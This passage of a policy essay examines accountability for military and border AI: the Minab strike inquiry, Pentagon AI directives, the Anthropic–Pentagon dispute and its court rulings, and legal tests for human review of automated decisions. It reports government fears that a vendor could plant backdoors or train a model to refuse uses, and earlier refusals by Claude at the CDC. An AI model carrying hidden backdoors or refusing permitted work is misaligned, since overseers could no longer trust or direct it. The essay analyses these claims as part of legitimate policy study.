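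Centcom has kept unusually tight control of the evidence. The military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages, and in the last, analysts, typically from the DIA, examine all the relevant intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered that stage for Minab. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace it, because an agency that might have played a part in the strike shouldn't examine it. That concern is fair for the DIA, which supplied the faulty data, but it applies equally to Centcom, which carried out the strike and has held the investigator's report since April. Only a handful of officers could read the interviews with the people involved, so commanders still choosing targets in Iran couldn't learn from them.

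In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff they intended to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not released it, and had not announced disciplining anyone over the strike.

A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft contains similar language. Under the House version, the Pentagon could delay sending the report by keeping the inquiry open, because the 30 days would not begin until the inquiry ended. Officials said in October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon maintained publicly that it was still going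 on.

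## The Pentagon's AI rules and its dispute with Anthropic over control of the model

After the Minab strike, Palantir argued that it wasn't responsible for the data its software used. Anthropic, whose model Claude ran inside that software, had wanted more say over how the military used its product. It refused to drop limits on autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a national security risk. The Pentagon says that officials, not suppliers, should set such limits. The strength of that argument depends partly on the rules those officials already work under.

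### Which rules are binding

The main rule is the Department of Defense's 2023 directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once someone activates them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive both reviews.

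As the configurers, the armed services design the weapons, train the operators and run the tests. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees testing during development, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. Once a weapon is in use, the services must arrange for it to be monitored, while the Chief Digital and AI Office evaluates the AI inside it and advises the defense secretary.

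As written, the directive assigns roles far more clearly than anything ICE or the Home Office has published. But it excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", so planning software such as Maven appears to fall outside it. A weapon that finds possible targets and alerts an operator can also be exempt from the senior review if the operator selects the targets. Operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the directive sets no minimum time for doing so. An officer who approved a target in 20 seconds, as Israeli officers reportedly did, would still have selected it, though he might have breached a separate duty to take appropriate care.

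Outsiders also can't tell how often the senior review happens. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 congressional research report that found no weapon known to have gone through the review under the earlier version of the directive. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

| Document | Is it binding? | Does it cover software that only advises? |
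|---|---|---|
| 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons | Yes, though the deputy secretary can waive the senior review | No, unless the software is part of a weapon |
| 2021 responsible AI tenets | No, they are guidance in a memo | Yes |
| January 2026 AI strategy | Yes, at least in its order on contract terms | Yes |

The six tenets call for oversight across the department, verification and "real-time monitoring". Alissa Czyz, who directed a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review of how the Pentagon applies them, described them as "a memo" and not a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The directive partly makes up for this for weapons by requiring any AI in them to follow the department's ethical principles and its plan for responsible AI. It has no equivalent requirement for software that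 only advises.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the AI strategy on 9 January 2026. One section is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It requires officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The most clearly binding rule on advisory software therefore removes suppliers' limits. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

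The Pentagon has also rearranged the offices that check AI. The Chief Digital and AI Office now reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Michael argues that the Pentagon's innovation offices had overlapping responsibilities and unclear authority. That is a fair complaint, and having one person in charge makes it easier to know whom to ask when something goes wrong. But Michael also helps approve autonomous weapons for development and oversees their early testing, so the office that should evaluate the AI independently now reports to someone who helps approve the weapons.

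The operational test director does not report to Michael, but in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within a week. He expected this to save $300 million a year. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that staffing has since partly recovered.

### Ten projects out of more than 300

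For its review, published on 14 October 2026, the GAO surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 Pentagon projects that use AI. Some identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance data or support tactical decisions. Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six had identified risks in using their project in operations, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment.

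ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the GAO selected its ten cases rather than drawing them at random. The cases show that some projects have misaligned requirements and give examples of what goes wrong, but they may not represent the rest. If the GAO had drawn them at random, the true share of projects with misaligned requirements could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, or roughly 40 to 220 out of 300. That range is too wide to tell whether the problem affects a minority or a majority of projects, but it would rule out a rare problem. If only 15 of the 300 projects had misaligned requirements, a random sample of ten would include four or more of them less than once in a thousand tries.

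The answers are also ambiguous. A team that has found risks may be doing its job, and the four officials who reported none may have safer tools or may not have looked as hard. "Don't know" could mean that another office handles monitoring, or that a project is too new to have a plan. The four misaligned projects are more worrying, because requirements determine what a supplier must build and what testers check.

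The GAO found that the division that helps the rest of the Pentagon apply the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the others during the reorganisation. By April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A working council meant to help offices solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department told the GAO that more cooperation could have eased difficulties they had during that gap.

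The GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the division's staffing needs. It argued that responsible practices help the military adopt AI faster, as Hegseth wants. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October.

### Anthropic's two limits

Judge Rita Lin's order in the California case sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after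 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables practices that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of separate records, too many for its staff to read. A model could read them all and assemble a profile of each person without anyone breaking a law.

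Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act, treating it as essential. He said the Act could compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions.

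Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Hegseth's. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that did business with the military to do business with Anthropic. Claude was still part of Maven when the war with Iran began the following morning.

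The formal designations, made under two different laws, are dated 3 March. On 4 March Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. It won in California on 27 August and lost two to one in the federal appeals court in Washington on 25 September. This account of the appeals ruling draws on National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* and MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

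| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Section 4713, on federal procurement |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | The same kinds of conduct, and also to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law is aimed at covert attacks | No, what matters is what the supplier does to the product |
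| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The difference in wording explains how the courts could reach opposite results on the designations. They also disagreed about the government's motive, and strong evidence supports the California order on that point. In his 2 March memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later he was close to a deal with the company, which is hard to explain if he believed it might sabotage American weapons.

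In the California case, the government first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. It later dropped that argument and claimed that the company might tamper with a future version. According to undisputed evidence in the case, Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude, and can't alter or shut down a model already in use. A deployed model also doesn't change on its own, so Matthias's responsibility gap doesn't arise in its original form.

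The appeals court worried instead that Anthropic could restrict Claude through training. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage". He noted that trained restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing things that government users asked for. The refusals the government cited in the California case occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

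These findings are compatible because Anthropic configures a model before delivery but has no control over it afterwards. It can't block a particular use of a Claude Gov model it has already delivered, but it could train the next version to refuse. Katsas's concern is therefore reasonable for future versions, although nothing in the California case suggested that Anthropic had secretly planned such a change.

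Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling. She thought Congress wrote the law to protect systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. In her view, the majority left contractors to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat.

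Together the rulings allow the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and defence contract work, but they do not allow Hegseth's wider order against all business with Anthropic. The government conceded that the wider order had no basis in the statute.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have decided by early December. Congress may settle part of the question before the court does. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account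 of the July hearing in California, mentions a defence bill that would prohibit designating a domestic company because it declined contract terms.

### What a vendor's limit does to responsibility

The government's case extends beyond Anthropic. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that operations become uncertain when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in MeriTalk, *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*).

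Voters can't remove Amodei, and a company with the power to prohibit the use of its model for mass surveillance can also prohibit uses that most voters want. Another supplier, for example, might refuse to let its model help defend a particular ally. Few people who welcomed Anthropic's limits would want every supplier to have that power over every policy.

The form of a limit determines how much power it gives the vendor. If a contract prohibits a use in advance, the official who signs it has accepted that restriction and can look for another supplier, and the vendor has no part in individual decisions. The vendor would have a part if officers had to ask its permission during an operation. Michael told the California court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If so, an Anthropic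 executive would have become an approver and would share responsibility for whatever happened while an officer waited for an answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but a procedure for exceptions would have looked like such a role to a commander.

The contractual limits were also a weak check on misuse. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude or enforce its policy by technical means, so it would have learned of a violation only if someone told it. Training a model to refuse would be a stronger check, but it would interfere more with operations, and the model might refuse in situations the company had not foreseen. More effective limits also give a vendor more influence over what the military does.

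An "any lawful use" standard somewhat favours the Pentagon, because its own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful. The Pentagon also wrote the directive on autonomous weapons and can waive or rewrite it. A contract with an outside company is harder to change quietly, since the company has to agree. Anthropic's limits therefore had some value as a check, even though the company could not enforce them.

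Anthropic's warning would affect who is responsible even if the company had no veto. Amodei told the Pentagon in writing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. If officials used it that way and it killed the wrong people, they could not plead ignorance in Thompson's sense. The warning would also protect Anthropic, much as the disclaimer on a facial recognition match protects the people who supplied the match. But because it is about a particular use and includes a reason, it would be more useful to an official than a general instruction to investigate further.

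### Control without understanding

If the Pentagon sets all the limits on the model, Hegseth and his commanders decide how to use it and are responsible for the results. They can take that responsibility properly only if they can find out what the model does.

Michael's memo makes this harder to assume. It described Claude as a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models, but it still feared that Anthropic might hide a harmful change in an update. If the Pentagon's tests can't find a fault that a supplier planted, they may also miss one that the supplier made by accident. Replacing Anthropic with a more agreeable company would reduce the risk of planted faults but not of accidental ones.

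Before the department approves a new Claude model for operational use, it and outside cloud providers give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its responses with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run the evaluation, which is better than relying on the vendor's figures. But a model can pass such a test and still mislead an officer if the record it summarises is wrong, as the one for the Minab school was. Finding such errors requires testing the whole process, with real databases and tired staff, and the Pentagon's test offices have been losing the kind of people who can do that.

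Removing a supplier is also slow. The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, even though Hegseth had determined that an urgent national security interest required immediate action. Anthropic pointed out the contradiction between banning contractors from using Claude and requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. The delay shows that officials had let operations depend on a product before agreeing who controlled it. It doesn't prove that the fear was false, because a commander may prefer a suspect tool to none in the first week of a war. *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026), published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, warns that the Pentagon is spending tens of billions of dollars to adopt new technology at breakneck speed, and that without safeguards, military AI could endanger civil liberties and lives.

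Like the buyer of the border system, the department had the most leverage before it signed, when it could have demanded a plan for replacing the model. In early 2026 its negotiators used their leverage to remove limits on the model's use. A clause requiring the supplier to help investigators after a failure would have done more for accountability, without giving the company any say over lawful operations.

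### What an approval button proves

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough. Oliverio reported that they were concerned that targeting software may move faster than people can verify its results. When an officer presses "approve", the log records who approved and when, but not whether the officer had the time and information to catch a mistake. If either was missing, the approval mainly establishes whom to blame.

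Commanders could slow down, but they fear losing to an enemy who doesn't. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, accepts that fear and argues for redesigning the review instead. A second AI system could challenge every recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before a commander sees it. Systems would also have to stay auditable, so that investigators could reconstruct how a bad strike happened, as they did after the one in Kabul in 2021.

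A second system might catch errors that a hurried officer would miss. Staff could also trust it too much, as some at Centcom reportedly trusted Maven to warn them about old intelligence. The article acknowledges automation bias and the danger that software may determine which options a commander sees. It treats these as problems for designers to solve, which seems optimistic because the Pentagon has filled only three of its ten responsible AI posts.

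The article also describes how British forces review targets. A legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether they should carry it out. A lawful strike might wreck ceasefire talks or lose the support of a local community, and no fixed rule determines whether it is worth doing. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the supplier has no say in the policy judgement, so officials have to make it themselves. An officer with 90 seconds per target has little chance to do so.

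## Laws on when a recommendation counts as the decision

An officer's approval can also determine which legal safeguards apply. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only in limited circumstances, and the person can then ask how the system works, have a human review the case and contest the result. If an official signs off each case, however, the agency can argue that the decision wasn't solely automated and that these safeguards don't apply. In the extreme case, it could avoid them by having an official approve every recommendation without reviewing it.

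Courts and legislators have tried to close this route, but they use different tests for when a signature counts as a human decision. Suppose a border officer receives 100 referrals from a scoring system like the one that flagged Marta Klein, spends a minute on each and accepts 98. Some tests would treat those 98 decisions as the officer's, while others would treat them as the machine's.

### The credit score that was itself a decision

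The best-known ruling concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay loans. After a lender turned down a woman whom the court papers call OQ, she asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to intervene. OQ went to court, and the German judges referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

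In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that Article 22 has three conditions. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA did this automatically. On the third condition, the court relied on the German court's finding that lenders draw "strongly" on the score and that a low one leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The score therefore counted as an automated decision in its own right, even though a lender made the final choice.

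The court's main reason was that the opposite ruling would leave nobody to explain the score. SCHUFA wouldn't have to, because it wouldn't count as having made the decision, and the lender generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Klein's officer, who saw only "74" and a one-line reason, was in the same position as the lender. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the organisation that has the information. It also makes this kind of scoring unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards.

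According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, it was less clear whether a score could be a decision at all, and the CJEU settled this by relying on the German court's description of how lenders use scores. The answer could be different if lenders often departed from the score. The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

### Why the ruling reaches police work only indirectly

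When police process personal data to prevent or investigate crime, a 2016 EU directive applies instead of the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive restricts decisions based solely on automated processing in terms similar to the GDPR's, so a court could give "decision" the same broad meaning that the SCHUFA ruling gave it under the GDPR. But a police force could argue that the ruling's reasoning doesn't apply to the directive. Neither law covers national security.

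The facts also differ. The CJEU stressed that its case involved three parties, with one organisation scoring a person and another acting on the score. A police force that calculates its own scores has all the information needed to explain them, so the gap that worried the court is smaller. The argument would fit better where one body runs the software and another makes the arrest, as in Michigan, where the state police sent Detroit's detectives a match without its similarity score.

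Spanish officers answer the questions used to calculate the VioGén score, so it would be harder to show that the processing was solely automated, even though the reported 95% agreement seems to amount to "almost all".

### What a human reviewer of air passengers has to do

A year and a half before the SCHUFA ruling, the same court considered a system that already required human review. A Belgian human rights group had challenged the rules on airline booking records (PNR). In each EU country, a passenger information unit uses software to compare these records with databases and with criteria the unit sets in advance. Someone in the unit must review every hit individually before passing it to the police or another authority.

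The CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) upheld the system but interpreted it narrowly, partly because the software was often wrong. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five out of every six people the software flagged were false matches. The court held that the system's suitability essentially depended on their review working properly.

The court therefore required each country to give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria for deciding whether a hit points to someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Reviewers must not pass on a hit if they find no reasonable suspicion or have reason to think the result is discriminatory. The unit must document its reviews so that others can check whether they were lawful. If a reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion where applicable. The court also wanted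 the units and their supervisory bodies to have enough staff and equipment.

These duties would have helped Klein. The unit may compare bookings only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have under alert, and an old inquiry that mentioned her address probably wouldn't qualify. The criteria must also take exonerating circumstances into account, and the police had cleared her. If she went to court, the judge would have to be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them. ICE, by contrast, kept its risk tool's output from immigration judges.

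The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria or weights without human intervention or review. The ruling therefore keeps Matthias's responsibility gap out of passenger screening. Its implications are less clear for a model that a unit trains once and then freezes. But the court also objected that if nobody can tell why a program flagged someone, a reviewer can't check the result properly and the passenger can't challenge it. That objection applies equally to a frozen model that nobody can interpret.

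### Meaningful involvement in the UK

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict things about a person.

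This wording makes it harder to rely on a signature, but the Act also relaxed the rules for decisions that count as solely automated. Under the old article, such decisions were unlawful if they had significant effects, unless an exception applied. An organisation can now generally make them if it tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

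Police have their own version, which covers only decisions with adverse effects. A force can withhold all four safeguards when necessary for reasons such as protecting an investigation, public security or national security. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. These reasons cover much of what police do, although the government's guide, *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, describes them as "certain, limited". The review may also come too late. If a system automatically held a traveller and an officer reviewed her case two hours later, she could miss her flight even if the force complied with the law.

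For the intelligence services the test is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A working override button would be enough to avoid that classification, even if nobody had ever pressed it. This test resembles Jiang and Naumov's strict definition of responsibility, whereas the "meaningful" test could take account of Naumov and Tao's objection that the person also needs to know when to press the button.

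The Act doesn't say what makes human involvement meaningful. A minister can decide by regulation that particular kinds of case do or don't qualify, if Parliament approves. Until a minister does so, the Information Commissioner's Office and the courts have to decide. Privacy International's complaint about the Home Office's IPIC tool would give the regulator a chance to do that.

### The American test of a principal basis

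US federal agencies work under M-25-21, a memo from the White House budget office (OMB) titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It classes a use of AI as high-impact if the output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees the decision. An output can be a principal basis without being the only one. On paper, then, human sign-off protects an agency less under the American test than under the GDPR's.

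The memo presumes that many security uses are high-impact, including risk assessments of individuals by law enforcement, facial recognition to identify suspects, and risk assessments of foreign nationals for asylum, detention or travel. An agency has to test a high-impact system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it, and offer people human review and an appeal where appropriate. Someone who didn't help develop the system has to review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The official's signature could help an investigator more than the officer's, because the official has read about the whole system rather than one referral.

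An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement of the memo, and small, short pilots are exempt. An official can also overcome the presumption by stating in writing that the output isn't a principal basis for the decision. The memo doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the safeguards for high-impact uses. For national security, the memo refers agencies to other policies, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which excludes software that isn't part of a weapon.

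The memo also excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so ICE's risk tool, which added up fixed points, would probably have been exempt. British and EU data protection law, however, covers automated processing of any kind. The Home Office says that nobody trained IPIC. A similar tool could therefore fall outside the American rules, but the British test is the same whether or not a tool was trained.

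In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, gave its own reading of "principal basis" for hiring. According to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* (2026), OPM said that an output generally isn't a principal basis if an authorised official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. For job applications, the official must look at the underlying record, not only the AI's summary. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) presents the guidance as an attempt to encourage more use of AI. The standard is demanding if agencies apply it honestly, but they could simply assert that their officials review the data independently.

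Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* lists Homeland Security and the Justice Department among those behind. Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, published its updated inventory in July.

FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes how the department used these exceptions. It decided that a database with facial recognition, which officers consult to detect visa fraud, was only an advanced search function and not a principal basis for decisions. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. ICE also removed its answers for a licence-plate reader and moved it back to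 pilot status, although it had been in operation since September 2025. Some of these changes may be justified, since a search tool can leave the decision open in a way that a score doesn't. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the department gave the least explanation for the decisions that most needed it.

The same update recorded that ICE had retired its "Hurricane Score", which rated people outside detention from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The department also raised one tool to high-impact, so reclassification doesn't always favour the agency.

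A traveller can do little about a bad classification. OMB states that the memo governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public. The memo also doesn't bind state or local police, so it wouldn't have applied to the search that led to Robert Williams's arrest.

### How the EU's AI Act divides the duties

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates systems by their use, whether or not a particular decision was automated. Its list of high-risk uses includes many in policing, migration and border control. A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision, for example because it does only preparatory work. But a system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption, so a border score like Klein's would still be high-risk.

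The Act then divides the duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system. When an agency buys its software, the vendor is the provider and the agency is the deployer, but an agency that builds its own software is both.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant. If Klein's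 officer couldn't see why she had scored 74, the provider may have failed to design a usable screen. The agency would be at fault if he could have found out but had only a minute per traveller.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this additional requirement for police and border authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

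The configurer's role fits this division least well. An agency that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, but changing a threshold that the provider designed to be adjustable probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification. Only the agency's general duties as a deployer would cover the analyst who kept the default of 70.

The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. A European army could therefore build a system like Lavender without following any of these rules. If police began to use the same software for criminal investigations, the Act would apply to that use.

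The duties for high-risk systems aren't in force yet either. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including policing and borders, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as machinery.

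### Ninety-eight acceptances out of a hundred

Before applying most of these tests to the border officer, a court would have to decide whether being sent for questioning is a significant effect. A few questions at the desk might not count, but Klein's three hours in an interview room probably would. If the effect is significant and each law covers the system, the results would be roughly as follows.

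| Law | What matters | Likely result | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR after the SCHUFA ruling | Whether the score plays a determining role | The score is an automated decision | What officers decide without seeing the score |
| EU passenger data rules | Whether someone reviewed each hit against objective criteria | The review looks inadequate | Written criteria and a record of each review |
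| UK rules for police and most other bodies | Whether human involvement was meaningful | Unclear | What the officer could see and whether he catches errors |
| UK rules for intelligence services | Whether a human had an opportunity to intervene | Not automated | Proof that he couldn't in fact reject a referral |
| US memo M-25-21 | Whether the output is a principal basis | High-impact | Proof that he reviewed the underlying records himself |
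| EU AI Act | Whether the provider and the agency made oversight possible | No high-risk duties until December 2027 | The design of the screen, the officer's training and his workload |

The acceptance rate matters most under the passenger data rules, because it can be compared with the rate across the EU. Reviewers there rejected the software's flags for at least 83 of every 100 people, while this officer rejected them for two. His unit's criteria could be far better than other units', but the unit would have to show that.

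Elsewhere, as with VioGén, a high acceptance rate doesn't determine whether a recommendation counts as the decision. Suppose that at one airport most referrals are for passports that their owners have reported stolen. The officer sees the report, compares the number with the one on the passport in front of him and is done in a minute. At another airport, the officer sees a score and a preselected button. Both officers accept 98 out of 100 referrals. The first has a good claim to meaningful involvement under British law and could say under the American memo that he checked the record himself, but the second could claim neither. At either airport, a British intelligence officer would pass the test that applies to intelligence officers.

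The SCHUFA ruling is harder to apply here. At both airports a referral almost always leads to questioning, so on a simple reading the software makes the decision at both. The first airport could reply that the stolen passport determined the outcome and that any officer would have stopped its holder even without a referral. It could support this with the test that Agudo recommends for VioGén, in which officers judge cases before they see the system's output.

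To find out whether the second officer is checking anything, a supervisor could add ten referrals with known errors to his queue, with someone ready to step in before a traveller is affected. If the officer normally caught half of such errors, he would miss all ten in only about one in a thousand such tests. Missing all ten would therefore be strong evidence that his involvement wasn't meaningful.

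It also matters who has to produce this evidence, because a traveller can't test an officer or see the officer's screen. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the basic rules on personal data, and an agency that has kept only a list of approvals could have difficulty doing so. The American memo leaves the classification to the agency itself and gives the traveller no right to challenge it.

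## Experiments on deference to algorithms and on blame

Laws that treat human review as a safeguard assume that officials can catch a machine's mistakes. Agencies' records seldom show whether officials can do this. Even the 95% agreement rate reported for VioGén could result from careful checking or from none. In an experiment, the researchers know the right answer and choose who gets bad advice, so they can see who follows it.

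An officer might accept a recommendation because she believes it, or because she expects less blame if it is wrong. Training might help with misplaced trust but would do little about the wish to avoid blame. Researchers have mostly studied the two motives separately.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each partly hidden plane.

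In most rounds a supposed teammate then gave advice, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to overrate it, and people who knew a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They measured each person's background in AI with a quiz and with questions about familiarity and experience, such as programming. The table gives their estimates of how often people switched their answers after advice from an AI.

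| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The results follow the predicted curve, but the differences are modest and the right-hand column is based on few people. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and three-quarters of the sample scored below 0.32 on a combined scale from 0 to 1.

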